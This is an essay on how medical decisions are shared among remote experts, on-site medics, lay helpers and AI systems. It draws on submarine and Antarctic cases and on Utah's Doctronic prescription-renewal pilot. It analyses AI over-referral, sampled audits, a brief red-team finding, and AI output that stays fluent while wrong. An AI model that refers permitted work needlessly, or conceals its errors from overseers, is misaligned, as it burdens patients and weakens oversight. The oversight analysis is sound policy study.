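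Calls of this kind make escalation a poor measure of doubt. If the ship's medic refers every case so that the surgeon shares responsibility, the surgeon gets a long queue and can't tell which cases are worrying. Clear standing orders could help by protecting medics who follow them from blame, so that a call would more often mean that something was wrong. The company that sells an AI may fear lawsuits even though the AI doesn't, and could set it to refer far more cases than the surgeon can usefully read.

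In real emergencies, the paramedics hardly consulted a doctor until they had stabilised the patient. They were often alone with untrained helpers and had no attention to spare for a headset, so they could not always consult a doctor even when one was available live.

Hellfritz and colleagues interviewed paramedics from one company, but no doctors or patients. The interviewer had worked there and knew eight of the paramedics. This probably made the paramedics more candid about bending the rules, but the interviews can't show how common rule-bending is.

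### Limits set before sailing

The Navy's doctors make some of their most important decisions before a submarine leaves port. A sailor with a disqualifying medical condition needs a waiver to go, and doctors consider whether the sailor's treatment could continue aboard, whether the corpsman could handle a flare-up, and how likely an evacuation would be. This screening can prevent cases at sea that the corpsman couldn't manage. The same approach with AI would mean asking before each voyage which illnesses the AI and the medic could handle together, and leaving ashore any passenger likely to develop an illness they couldn't handle.

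The medicine chest also limits what a corpsman can do. A standard list determines which drugs, equipment and supplies the submarine carries, and a corpsman can't give a drug that isn't on board. This limit holds even when nobody is watching, and persuasion can't get around it. Written permission is easier to stretch, but it can be more exact because it can depend on the setting and the corpsman's training. For example, corpsmen on submarines may treat soft-tissue infections without a doctor's direct supervision under a protocol that doesn't exist for corpsmen on surface ships, who attend a different school.

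Corpsmen's experience supports the narrow conclusion that qualified people can exercise authority over a case by limiting in advance what anyone may do in it, even if they can't be reached when the illness begins. A capable AI would not necessarily be safe under the same rules, because they rely on the corpsman to make the diagnosis and report it honestly. The wind-farm paramedics show how even well-meaning people adjust their description of a case to get the permission they want.

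For an AI, it seems safer to put the strictest limits on the action, whatever the diagnosis. An order that allows antibiotics "for suspected appendicitis" depends on the AI's opinion. An order could instead allow two named antibiotics, up to a fixed dose, for no more than 24 hours without a surgeon's reply, and only after the medic has asked about allergies. It could also advise the captain to stay within helicopter range until the surgeon replies. The medic can check the drug, dose and time, and the captain can check the ship's position. If the sailor has a blocked bowel instead, the AI could still keep him on the wrong treatment for a day, but it couldn't extend that treatment by sounding more certain.

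## Individual cases from isolated stations and submarines

Fleet records show what rules people worked under, but they rarely show how someone reached a particular decision, as individual cases do. Four of the five cases below concern how to treat a sick person, and the fifth concerns whether to fire a nuclear weapon.

### An operation the captain ordered

In September 1942, Wheeler Lipes, a pharmacist's mate (Navy corpsman), removed seaman Darrel Rector's appendix aboard the submerged USS Seadragon. Naval History and Heritage Command's *Submarine Squadron TWO Report* (1942) is the squadron doctor's official account. Rector came to Lipes with belly pain on 8 September. Lipes recorded appendicitis as a possibility and watched him for three days, while his temperature rose to 102.4°F and his belly became rigid. Lipes then informed the captain, who ordered an operation. It took a little over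 two and a half hours from the first ether to the last stitch. The squadron doctor first examined the scar six weeks later.

Lipes had often assisted surgeons but had never removed an appendix himself. In *Oral History*, Lipes (1987) recalled that the captain asked what he was going to do, and he answered, "Nothing." The captain said that he fired torpedoes every day and some missed. Lipes replied that he couldn't fire this one and miss. The captain asked whether he could do the surgery and, when Lipes said yes, ordered him to do it. The Naval Submarine League's *Remembering Doc* makes Lipes sound less reluctant. In that version, he said he could operate but wasn't authorised to, so the captain wrote an authorisation into Rector's medical record.

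In the loss model, the person with less medical knowledge could only slow things down. On the Seadragon, according to Lipes, the captain pushed him into acting, although Lipes knew more medicine and was more cautious. The captain asked whether Lipes could operate, but he also needed to know whether operating was safer than waiting, and nobody aboard had the evidence to answer that. A captain who dislikes an AI's advice to wait could make the same mistake.

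The captain was more useful once the operation had begun. He wrote down observations of the patient every one to four minutes, and the crew accounted for all 71 sponges. On a later submarine, the captain planned to have his second in command read the surgical manual aloud and check that the corpsman followed it exactly. A layperson can do this check, which would catch a skipped step. It wouldn't have helped with Lipes's worst moment, when he opened the belly and couldn't see the appendix. He found it by feeling underneath the gut.

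The Navy's doctors had mixed feelings. The squadron doctor praised the "cautious restraint" before the operation and called the result entirely satisfactory, but did not want to encourage major surgery by people who weren't surgeons. Lipes recalled consternation at the Bureau of Medicine and Surgery, and *Wheeler Lipes dies at age 84* reports talk of a court-martial. He thought the doctors were afraid that everyone in the fleet would look for a chance to operate. He also thought they had forgotten that commanding officers would prevent this, although his own commanding officer had ordered the operation.

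*History of Submarine Medicine in World War II* (Shilling and Kohl, 1947) describes the rule that followed, "Never resort to surgery." The Navy taught it to future captains as well as to pharmacist's mates, which made sense if captains might order an operation. The Navy reasoned that diagnoses made at sea without a laboratory might be wrong more often than right, and that most patients with real appendicitis would recover without surgery. The prescribed treatment was bed rest, no food, ice packs and sulfa drugs, with penicillin added when it became available.

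It is less clear how directly the Seadragon operation led to the rule. The obituary says that the operation forced the Surgeon General to set protocols. Defense Media Network's *Appendectomy on a Submarine* says that rest, ice and a liquid diet were already the prescribed treatment when Lipes operated. Both could be true if the treatment came first and the ban on surgery later. Shilling and Kohl date the ban to the end of the first year of the war. At about that time, in December 1942, pharmacist's mates on two other submarines operated, and both patients lived. Shilling and Kohl list no later operations.

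### What lay assistants could watch for

Leonid Rogozov had the medical knowledge that Lipes lacked, but he was also the patient. He was the only doctor among 12 people at Novolazarevskaya, a new Soviet station in Antarctica. *Auto-appendectomy in the Antarctic*, by his son Vladislav Rogozov and Bermel, tells the story from Leonid's reports and from diaries. He fell ill on 29 April 1961 and recognised appendicitis at once. Antibiotics and cooling didn't stop it, snowstorms ruled out a flight, and the ship wouldn't be back for a year. At two in the morning on 1 May he began to operate on himself under local anaesthetic, mostly by touch. The operation took an hour and 45 minutes, and he was back at work within two weeks.

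Whether he needed permission is uncertain. Rogozov and Bermel write that contact with the outside world was no longer possible. The Daily Star's *The man who cut out his own appendix*, which draws on an interview with the same son, says that the station's commander had to get Moscow's approval. Perhaps the medical article meant only that nobody could travel in or out. If Moscow did review the plan, officials there could probably have added little to the judgment of a surgeon who could feel the pain himself. They were also concerned that his death would be bad publicity for the Soviet Antarctic programme.

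Rogozov gave each assistant a narrow job. Alexandr Artemev, a meteorologist, handed him instruments, and Zinovy Teplinsky, a mechanic, held a mirror and aimed the lamp. The station's director stood by in case either of them felt sick. If Rogozov lost consciousness, they were to inject him from syringes he had already filled and give him artificial respiration. This was a very good standing order because they could tell when to follow it without medical training.

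Rogozov's assistants could also have watched for long pauses. He rested for 20 to 25 seconds every four or five minutes, so a pause of a full minute would have been a warning, as would a slow or confused answer to a simple question. They could have counted the instruments going in and coming out. But they couldn't have judged the surgery itself, because a mistaken cut would have looked much like an intended one to a mechanic holding a mirror. Rogozov accidentally cut into his gut, noticed, and sewed it up, then worried that he had made other cuts without noticing.

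The assistants might have revived him, but none of them could have finished the operation. *Three Centuries of Appendicectomy* describes an earlier case in which an American surgeon, Bertram Alden, started to remove his own appendix and one of his assistants threatened to leave the room unless he stopped. Alden gave way and the assistant completed the operation. The threat was reasonable because the assistant could take over. Artemev would only have made things worse by walking out. The power to interrupt a half-finished task is useful if stopping is safe or if somebody else can finish it.

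Artemev and Teplinsky later admitted that they had nearly fainted, so keeping a third man in reserve was sensible. An overseer may fail at the same time and for the same reason as the person they are watching.

An AI system gives fewer outward signs of trouble than Rogozov, who turned pale, sweated and slowed down as he weakened. An AI that has misread a scan may write as fluently as before, so the ship's medic would do better to watch the sailor than the AI's output. A rule such as "stop the drip and call if he gets a rash or his breathing becomes difficult" works even if the AI reports that all is well.

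### Specialists far away and colleagues nearby

Jerri Nielsen, the only doctor among 41 people spending the winter of 1999 at the South Pole, had regular contact with specialists, unlike Rogozov, but she took a while to use it. According to her account in *Treating Your Own Breast Cancer* (Woods, 2006), she found a lump in her breast in early March, a few weeks after the last plane had left. She told nobody at the station for about three months because she thought nobody could rescue her and saw no reason to upset people. CancerNetwork reports that she meanwhile trained colleagues to take over from her, telling them only that she needed assistance, and that after a couple of months she confided by e-mail in a doctor friend. He put her in touch with an oncologist, Kathy Miller.

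Things moved faster once the authorities knew. According to *On Medical Status of South Pole Personnel* (Erb, 1999), the National Science Foundation, which runs the station, had begun consulting medical experts by 17 June. An Air Force plane dropped medical supplies by parachute 24 days later, on 11 July.

Nielsen wrongly concluded that nobody could help her because nobody could fetch her. She knew medicine but had no particular reason to know what the Air Force could do in the dark at such temperatures. A medic or an AI deciding whether to escalate a case on a ship could just as easily underestimate the help available, such as a helicopter within range or another ship with a doctor. It seems safer to base escalation on the patient's symptoms than on a guess about whether the call will help.

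Doctors in the United States told her by e-mail that she needed a biopsy right away, according to ABC News' *PrimeTime*. She trained a welder to help, and they took turns removing tissue. She numbed only the skin because she had to feel where the lump was. A computer technician who had spent months assembling equipment made slides, from which the doctors at home diagnosed cancer. A mechanic and a maintenance man then gave her chemotherapy through a drip. They had no pump, and the wrong drip rate could have killed her, so they timed the drops with a watch.

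This division of work suited the people involved. The mechanic couldn't have chosen the drug, but he could count drops as accurately as an oncologist. The specialists could tell whether a slide was clear enough to read, though they never touched the patient. Relying on Nielsen to connect the two groups was a weakness, because she was also the person most likely to become too ill to work. Without her, her colleagues could have kept counting drops but would have had trouble answering a specialist's questions.

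Tiboni (1999) reported later that month, in *Videoconferences give NSF worker link to doctors*, that video calls had begun two days after the airdrop and that the station was using them every night. Advice now took hours at most, but a flight out was still months away. The National Science Foundation's *Update on South Pole Situation* (1999) explains that planners wanted the temperature to be at least −50°C before landing a plane at the Pole. In greater cold, nobody could reliably predict how fuel and hydraulics would behave, and the skis might not slide well enough for take-off. Her doctors recommended that she leave at the earliest safe opportunity, and the mission's planners decided when that was. She left in October, about seven months after finding the lump.

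Her cancer stayed in remission until August 2005, according to Medical Xpress (2009), and she died in 2009. The years of remission suggest that the arrangement worked well enough to get her to a hospital, but they don't show whether she would have lived longer if she had spoken up in March.

### A patient told to wait

In 2011, Renee-Nicole Douceur, 58, was managing the same station for the contractor Raytheon. In late August she began to have trouble with her vision, language and memory. She and the station's doctors believed she had had a stroke, and she asked for an emergency flight. The doctors supported her request, but people far away refused it. She reached New Zealand on 17 October, about seven weeks after her symptoms began.

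Daily Kos (2011), which campaigned for her, argued for evacuating her immediately. The doctors at the Pole wanted her evacuated as soon as possible because they had no brain scanner and lacked drugs a hospital would stock for a stroke. Her relatives set up a website and petitioned the White House to overrule Raytheon and the National Science Foundation.

The officials replied that sending a plane was too dangerous and that her condition wasn't life-threatening, as Fox News reported that October. They also blamed the weather, according to the Associated Press (2011). The flight carried some medical risk too, and Douceur herself worried that an unpressurised plane might cause further damage or another stroke, as she said in *Sick US South Pole scientist flown to New Zealand* (2011).

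Earlier flights give each side some support, because they showed that flying in the cold season was possible but dangerous. In April 2001, a small plane landed at the Pole at −69°C to collect the station's doctor, Ron Shemenski, whom one headline called a "reluctant patient". *South Pole Medevac 2001* records that the plane's skis froze to the ground and the crew had trouble thawing the plane out. The National Science Foundation sent aircraft for another patient in September 2003 (National Science Foundation, 2003).

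A neurologist later concluded that Douceur had had a stroke and expected her to recover well but not completely, the Associated Press reported. The station's doctors had diagnosed her correctly, and the officials had been right that she would survive the wait. Neither fact settles whether she should have waited, because nobody knows how much better she would have recovered with earlier care. The damaged blood vessel was too small to show up on the hospital's scans, so a scanner might have been less useful to the doctors than her supporters hoped, though it could have helped them rule out bleeding.

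The dispute was only partly medical. Suppose a winter flight has a 1% chance of a crash that kills three crew members and the patient, an expected loss of 0.04 lives. The flight is then worthwhile only if it cuts the patient's risk of death by more than four percentage points, or prevents a disability that people would consider equally bad. These figures are invented, but they show how two honest groups could agree entirely about the stroke and still disagree about whether to fly. The doctors at the Pole knew more about the stroke, and the officials presumably knew more about the risks of flying.

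Each side also had a stake in the decision, since the agency and the contractor would have had to answer for a crash and the patient would have lived with the effects of a delay. The only way around this that I can see is to separate the estimates, so that doctors judge how much an early flight would help, pilots judge how dangerous it would be, and a named person weighs the two and gives reasons. The foundation did roughly this in 2016, when it launched a winter evacuation after consulting outside medical professionals (U.S. Antarctic Program, *South Pole Medical Evacuation Flight*, 2016).

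Whoever refuses a request should also say what would reverse the refusal. If the surgeon ashore tells the medic that the sailor can wait for port, the medic needs to know which changes, such as a rising pulse or a rigid belly, would mean the sailor can no longer wait.

### A veto without better information

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American ships dropped depth charges around the Soviet submarine B-59 without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. In the popular version, told in National Geographic's *You (and almost everyone you know) owe your life to this man*, Moscow had been silent for days when the captain, Valentin Savitsky, ordered the torpedo readied and his second in command approved. Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer also aboard, refused to agree, and so prevented a nuclear war.

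Other accounts make Arkhipov's part less clear. Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on the submarine, recalled that Savitsky gave the order in a rage, then calmed down after talking to Arkhipov and the political officer, and decided to surface. Orlov did not describe a formal vote that Arkhipov blocked. Arkhipov's own later recollections put the danger after the submarine had surfaced, when American aircraft flew low over it and the captain might have taken this for an attack. Arkhipov may well have helped calm the captain, but it isn't established that his refusal alone prevented a launch, or that Savitsky would have fired without it.

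The case is still useful for thinking about vetoes, because Arkhipov heard the same explosions as the captain and knew no more about whether a war had started. If his objection had any value, it came from his judgment or temperament, not from better information. The ship's medic, by contrast, knows less medicine than the AI but may know more about the patient.

A veto like this can be worthwhile when one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. If wrongly firing does 1,000 times as much harm as wrongly holding fire, the veto does more good than harm when more than about one objection in 1,000 is correct. The medic's objections had to be right more often, 15% of the time, to break even, because delay could hurt the sailor too.

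The people who must agree also need to judge independently. Suppose that each of three officers would wrongly agree to fire 30% of the time. If their judgments were independent, all three would wrongly agree only 2.7% of the time. But heat, exhaustion and explosions affect everyone aboard. If each officer would wrongly agree 90% of the time in the worst fifth of situations and 15% of the time in the others, each would still do so 30% of the time overall, but all three would do so about 15% of the time instead of 2.7%.

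For a step as serious as leaving helicopter range, requiring the captain's agreement as well as the medic's would protect the ship better than asking a second copy of the AI, which would tend to make the same mistakes as the first. The captain can ask what would happen if the diagnosis were wrong, even without understanding it.

### What the cases can show

| Case | Who had the relevant knowledge | Who decided | Wait for outside help | What followed |
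|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seadragon, 1942 | Lipes, in part | The captain | Six weeks after surgery | The patient recovered |
| Novolazarevskaya, 1961 | Rogozov, who was the patient | Rogozov, perhaps with Moscow's approval | About a year | He recovered |
| South Pole, 1999 | Nielsen and distant specialists | Nielsen and her doctors on treatment, officials on flights | Weeks for drugs, seven months for a flight | Remission until 2005 |
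| South Pole, 2011 | Station doctors on the stroke, officials on the flight | The officials | About seven weeks | Good but incomplete recovery expected |
| B-59, 1962 | Nobody aboard knew whether war had begun | The captain, after disputed discussions | No contact for days | The submarine surfaced without firing |

A single case can prove that something is possible. A mechanic can give chemotherapy safely with a watch, at least for a while, and a captain can order surgery that the person with more medical knowledge hadn't proposed. A case can also show how an arrangement worked or went wrong, as when Nielsen's mistaken belief that nobody could help delayed the airdrop. It can't show how often any of this happens, because people tend to tell the dramatic cases.

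Retellings also make the cases more dramatic. Time's *Medicine*, a wartime report, gave a Seadragon officer's account in which Rector's temperature was 106°F before the operation and the pharmacist's mate, Lipes, had "once witnessed" an appendectomy. The official report gives Rector's highest temperature as 103.6°F, reached after the operation, and Lipes said he had assisted in the operating room many times. Lipes remembered the appendix as five inches long, but *Remembering Doc* makes it nine. Rogozov wrote in his diary that his appendix would have burst within a day, whereas LITFL's *Leonid Rogozov* describes a hole in it two centimetres across.

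Failures are published, but often only because someone was there to rescue the patient. *Attempted Self-Operation for Recurrent Appendicitis* (1916) describes a 19-year-old in Oklahoma who cut himself open with a knife he had recently used on pigs, fainted, and fell out of bed. A doctor whom the family had already called arrived almost immediately, and the young man survived. If the doctor had been a day's ride away, the patient would probably have died and the case would not have been published. Research reviews can have a similar bias. Woldaregay, Walderhaug and Hartvigsen (2017), in *Telemedicine Services for the Arctic*, set out partly to identify successful services, and included only studies of services that had been implemented and evaluated, so any service that failed before then would be missing.

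The best remedy is to count every case, including the uneventful ones. Shilling and Kohl did this for appendicitis by going through 1,489 wartime patrol reports. Pharmacist's mates had diagnosed or suspected it 127 times. Three patients had surgery at sea and all survived, which is compatible with a true death rate as high as 63%. As far as Shilling and Kohl knew, none of the other 124 died either, which suggests a rate below about 2.4%. Some of those 124 had operations after reaching port, and ten of the 127 probably had a ruptured appendix. The count also misses the last patrols of submarines that sank, because they sent in no reports. Even so, it supports the order never to attempt surgery at sea, although the famous operation makes such surgery look lifesaving.

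Most of the 127 diagnoses were never confirmed, and some were surely wrong. This matters less than it might seem for choosing a rule, because a pharmacist's mate had to act on the diagnosis he could make at the time. One patrol report from early 1942 describes a man with every symptom of appendicitis. The crew were preparing to operate when he began to vomit violently and the pain subsided. He turned out to have a stomach or bowel disorder, and was up and about within two weeks.

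If they had started an hour earlier and he had lived, his shipmates might have told the story as another life saved by surgery. An AI's successes could mislead a shipping company in the same way. To avoid this, the company would need to record every recommendation, including those the medic refused, and later find out from a hospital what had been wrong with the patient.

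## AI systems already working under divided authority

Doctronic's AI has handled prescription renewals in Utah since January 2026, and the state requires the company to log every decision the AI makes. The company's agreement with the state also sets out how doctors will loosen their control, first approving each renewal, then reviewing it afterwards, and then checking only a sample. Utah is a better test of widening a medical AI's authority in stages than the guardrailed version of AMIE, which always waited for a doctor.

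### What the AI may renew

Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) presents the pilot as a way to reduce the delays that make people with chronic illnesses miss doses. As on the ship, waiting for a doctor itself does some harm. State and federal laws technically don't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions. According to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), Utah officials waived these restrictions, and the federal Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene.

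The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. The parties signed it in October 2025, despite the word "draft" in the title. The AI may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician has already prescribed the drug, but it may not start a new drug or change the treatment. The patient first proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software then checks Surescripts, a service that holds records of dispensed drugs, and passes the case to a doctor if it finds a newer prescription with a different dose. Otherwise the AI asks the patient whether the drug is working, and about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illness and any laboratory tests that were due.

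The permitted list began with about 190 drugs, including statins, blood-pressure pills, inhalers, antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), it excludes controlled substances, injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The sailor's antibiotic would be excluded both as a new prescription and as a short course. The office's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives the general rule that the office becomes less willing to test a use as the harm from a wrong answer gets greater and harder to undo.

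Most of these renewals are fairly reversible. A doctor who disagrees with the renewal of a blood-pressure pill can usually phone the patient the next day, before the pill has done much damage. The same list includes blood thinners, and a day's delay is more dangerous when a patient taking one has begun to bleed internally.

The signed agreement has three phases:

| Phase | Patients | What Doctronic's doctors do |
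|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Review every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Review every renewal afterwards |
| Three | Everyone after that | Review 5–10% of renewals each month |

In phase one, the AI's prescription renewals are held for review. In phase two, they are reviewed after the fact, and in phase three the AI comes close to acting alone, with an audit. In every phase, the AI must refer complicated or contradictory cases to a doctor, and the patient can ask for one at any point. Pharmacists can see that an AI generated the renewal and can send it to a Doctronic doctor. The state can end the agreement at any time for any reason.

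The patient and the pharmacist divide the present overseer's job between them. The patient may not connect last week's dizzy spell with the pill, while the pharmacist would but hasn't heard about it. Either could stop a bad renewal if they talked, but a quick, automated service may make that conversation less likely.

Every renewal carries a doctor's name, even when no doctor has looked at it. The office says the doctor approves it either directly or through the protocol that doctors set for the AI. From phase two onwards, the protocol therefore works much like a standing order at sea. The state has also agreed not to discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on such a renewal. This is fair to the doctor, who may never have seen the case, but it also means the name on the label is weak evidence that anyone checked the renewal.

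### Two hundred and fifty of what?

Published accounts disagree about when phase one ends. The signed agreement sets the threshold by number of patients, while Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a law firm's note, gives it as 250 renewals of each drug class. The difference comes from a later amendment. Under the current rule, described in the office's FAQ, each group of medicines moves to phase two separately, after 250 prescriptions within that group, and only if the office approves. The FAQ gives the old threshold as 250 prescriptions in total, which differs slightly from the agreement, since a patient with three drugs would count once under the agreement and three times under the FAQ's version.

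The amendment makes the test much more informative. If doctors find no serious errors in 250 renewals, the true rate of serious errors is probably below 1.2%. Under the old rule, most of the 250 might have been for statins and antidepressants. If only ten were for blood thinners, finding no serious errors would have ruled out only error rates above about 26% for those drugs, but the AI could still have begun renewing them without prior approval.

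The sources also disagree about phase two, and this disagreement may matter more. In April 2026 the state still described it as a period when clinicians review renewals soon after the AI issues them. In Dinsmore's note, review of a random sample of about 10% directly follows phase one, and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* also gives a 10% sample for phase two. The FAQ doesn't mention this change. If clinicians reviewed all of the next 1,000 cases and found no serious errors, that would suggest a serious error rate below 0.3%, whereas finding none in a tenth of those cases would suggest only a rate below 3%. Dropping the full review would therefore lose most of the information the middle phase could provide.

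Reviewing only a sample of cases is a slow way to catch a repeated mistake. Suppose the AI keeps overlooking the same drug interaction. With a 10% sample, it would have to make that error 29 times before there was a 95% chance that a doctor had reviewed at least one example. With a 5% sample, it would have to make the error 59 times. These figures roughly double if the doctor recognises the error only half the time, and the reviewers in the AMIE trial seem to have fixed fewer than half of the errors they saw.

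A monthly review may also come too late for the patient concerned. Someone who gets a 30-day supply at the start of the month could have taken all of it before the doctor opens the file. With a 90-day supply, the doctor could still stop two-thirds of the tablets. The review can therefore do less about the shorter renewal, even though a shorter supply looks more cautious. The exception is when the patient has to come back through the system for the next renewal and the doctor's correction blocks it.

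### What the first figures measure

In May 2026 the state published results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor. Doctors agreed with 91% of its recommendations, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. In the remaining 9% of cases, the first doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second doctor then looked at the request. Fierce Healthcare also gives a figure of 97%, which is the share of cases in which at least one of the two doctors thought the renewal appropriate. Both figures come from the state's data sheet.

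Out of 100 requests, the results come to roughly this:

| What the AI did | What the doctors thought | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | First doctor agreed | 66 |
| Recommended renewal | First doctor wanted more information, second did not | 4 |
| Recommended renewal | Neither doctor approved as it stood | 2 |
| Passed the case to a doctor | Doctor agreed that this was appropriate | 19 |
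| Passed the case to a doctor | Doctor thought this overly cautious | 9 |

The 97% figure is biased in the AI's favor because a second doctor reviewed only the cases in which the first had objected. Nobody has published how often a second doctor would have questioned renewals that the first accepted. If the rate were one in 20, both doctors would have approved only about 86% of the AI's recommendations.

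The state's choice of figure could decide whether an AI advances. For its newer pilots, in which an AI may start a treatment, the office requires at least 95% agreement with doctors before it allows review after the fact. Doctronic's AI would fail that test on the first figure and pass it on the second. The agreement Doctronic signed includes how often the AI matches doctors among its benchmarks but sets no pass mark.

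Doctronic's AI seems to distinguish between cases. It agreed with the first doctor in about 85% of them, while a program that always recommended renewal would have agreed in about 74%, assuming that "overly cautious" meant the doctor would have renewed. When the AI disagreed with doctors, it usually made the safer recommendation.

The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with one another. That is encouraging, but it also shows that the doctors' judgment is a noisy standard. The second doctors disagreed with about two-thirds of the first doctors' objections. Either the first doctors objected too readily or the second doctors were too lenient, and only the patients' later outcomes could show which.

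Further reasons for caution are that the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, the sample was small, and the state had only begun to arrange an independent evaluation. The doctors also judged each case on the information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a new kidney problem and the AI didn't ask, the doctor would agree with the AI's wrong decision.

About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's update, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated none of its disagreements with doctors above "minor-to-moderate" risk. An outside team that tried to misuse the system found potential weaknesses, though the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefit.

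Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more renewals after seeing which referrals were too cautious. The state saw less urgency, and called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system. Tuning would spare doctors some of the nine unnecessary referrals in every 100 requests, but it would probably also eliminate some of the 19 useful ones. Changing the threshold would also make the program's record partly outdated, because its first 250 renewals show how often doctors agreed with the old version.

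### The medical board's objections

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the program immediately. The board had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It argued that a renewal is a clinical decision, because the doctor has to look for side effects and new interactions, adjust the dose, and check whether the drug still works. A patient who keeps renewing without this assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

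The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) says that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, that the AI had to carry out the assessment the board described, and that a licensed doctor was still approving every renewal. Officials also noted that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed the letter and that the board's role was advisory, and they invited the board to examine the data.

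Doctors' approval of every renewal is a good argument against immediate suspension, but it doesn't address the worry about what happens after phase one, which is meant to end that approval. The American College of Physicians made this point in its own letter, arguing that agreement rates alone don't establish that the tool is safe to use independently across real-world patients.

Alan Smith, who chairs the board, said at a meeting that an AI's interpretation can be only as good as its information, and that patients leave things out, on purpose or by accident, according to minutes from the State of Utah. The office largely concedes this in its May memorandum, which describes a full medical record as a clinical narrative and the Surescripts data as a record of filled prescriptions. The Surescripts data would show that a patient collected her tablets, but not that she has since become pregnant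 or developed kidney disease. The memorandum adds that this matters most in managing chronic illness, which is what the pilot does.

The office still decided not to require access to the full record. About 22% of adults in Utah have no regular primary care provider, by one estimate, and a strict rule might exclude the people the service could help most. Instead, the office recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or have a free video appointment, and write down the reason if they decline. The office also argued that pharmacists and telehealth doctors already renew prescriptions with limited information. This is a reasonable comparison for the average renewal, but an AI can issue far more renewals than a pharmacist helping a regular customer, so missing information could affect more people before anyone noticed.

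The memorandum's case relies partly on the drug list having already excluded the medicines for which laboratory results matter most. Its own recommendations weaken that argument, because they would require current laboratory values for three drugs that affect clotting and a blood test for chlorthalidone, a diuretic. If those tests are necessary, the original list still included medicines for which laboratory results matter.

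The dispute changed the pilot. The board and the office set up a joint working group, and the office removed flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, and butalbital, a headache drug, from the list. The memorandum also proposed deleting a clause in Doctronic's terms that denied any malpractice liability, and no longer applying a cap on damages of $200 or six months' fees, whichever was greater. These changes would give the company more reason to look for its AI's mistakes, because it could have to pay more for them.

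Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in phase one after seven months. The agreement's 12-month term ended in October 2026, and according to the office's FAQ, the office has to decide whether to continue it. It is unclear whether the office has extended the agreement or moved any group of drugs into phase two, and as of early December there are no public results from an AI renewing prescriptions in Utah without prior approval.

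Utah has meanwhile widened the program. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (Vaidya, 2026) reported three more approvals in October, for systems that could eventually provide care plans and drugs without human review. *Legion Health raises $17M to let AI renew psychiatric prescriptions in Utah* (Constantin, 2026) describes another pilot, planned for the end of the year, in which a clinician checks the first 250 requests. Widening one system's authority in stages does little good if the state approves the next systems before the first has produced any evidence from its later stages.

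### AI support for less specialised health workers

In Utah a doctor checks what the AI proposes, while in a Nairobi study the AI checked the clinician's work. The study took place at Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics staffed largely by clinical officers, who have less training than doctors. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025), a joint study by Penda and OpenAI, tested a program that reads the clinician's notes during the visit and comments only when it finds a possible problem. A green light means no concern, yellow means advice that the clinician can ignore, and red means the clinician must look at the warning before going on.

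The AI can interrupt the clinician with a warning, but it can't prescribe, block a treatment or call in a doctor, and the clinician can overrule even a red warning. This arrangement suits a clinician who can examine the patient and has some idea of what the warning means. It also avoids a problem in the experiments with laypeople and chatbots, because the clinician writes down a view of the case before the AI comments.

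The study covered 39,849 visits to 15 clinics. Independent doctors who rated a sample of the visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. There was no clear difference in how many patients later reported that they weren't better. The errors may still have mattered, because most people who visit a primary care clinic recover anyway, and a study would have to be very large to detect the few who don't.

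Clinicians ignored many of the tool's red warnings until Penda had colleagues explain the tool and give feedback on its use. The share of visits that ended with a red warning still in place then fell to about 20%, compared with about 40% among clinicians who couldn't see the warnings. A company that installed an AI on a ship and gave the medic only a manual might benefit much less from it.

Even 20% is hard to interpret, because some of those clinicians were wrong to ignore the warning and others were right because they knew something that wasn't in the notes. A clinic could estimate how many were right by having a doctor review a sample of ignored warnings the next day, which wouldn't take up any of the patients' time.

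AI can also help with a physical skill. In *Artificial Intelligence–Guided Lung Ultrasound by Nonexperts* (Baloescu et al., 2025), health workers without ultrasound expertise scanned 176 patients, using software instructions on how to move the probe. Experts judged about 98% of the examinations good enough for diagnosis, much the same as when experts did the scanning. The software made no treatment decisions. On the ship, this guidance would give the surgeon better images, which could be worth more than a faster reply according to the loss model, though good results with lungs don't guarantee good images of an appendix.

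ASHABot, which Ramjee and colleagues described in 2025, answers questions from community health workers in India over WhatsApp. It forwards questions it can't answer to the workers' supervisors, who are nurse-midwives, and adds their delayed replies to its knowledge base. The health workers liked having somewhere private to ask basic or sensitive questions, but they came to treat the answers as infallible. The supervisors worried about the extra work and about being accountable for their replies.

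The supervisors saw only the questions that the chatbot flagged as ones it couldn't answer. Confident wrong answers never reached them, and workers who thought the chatbot infallible had no reason to pass those answers on. The study measured people's experience, not their patients' health, so it can't show how often this happened. Sending the supervisors a few random answers each week would be an easy way to find out.

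### When users approve what they can't assess

People who use AI agents to write software face a faster version of the medic's problem. The agent asks permission to run a command or edit a file, and the user must click to allow it. Some users are programmers who could judge the request if they took the time, but others can't read the command.

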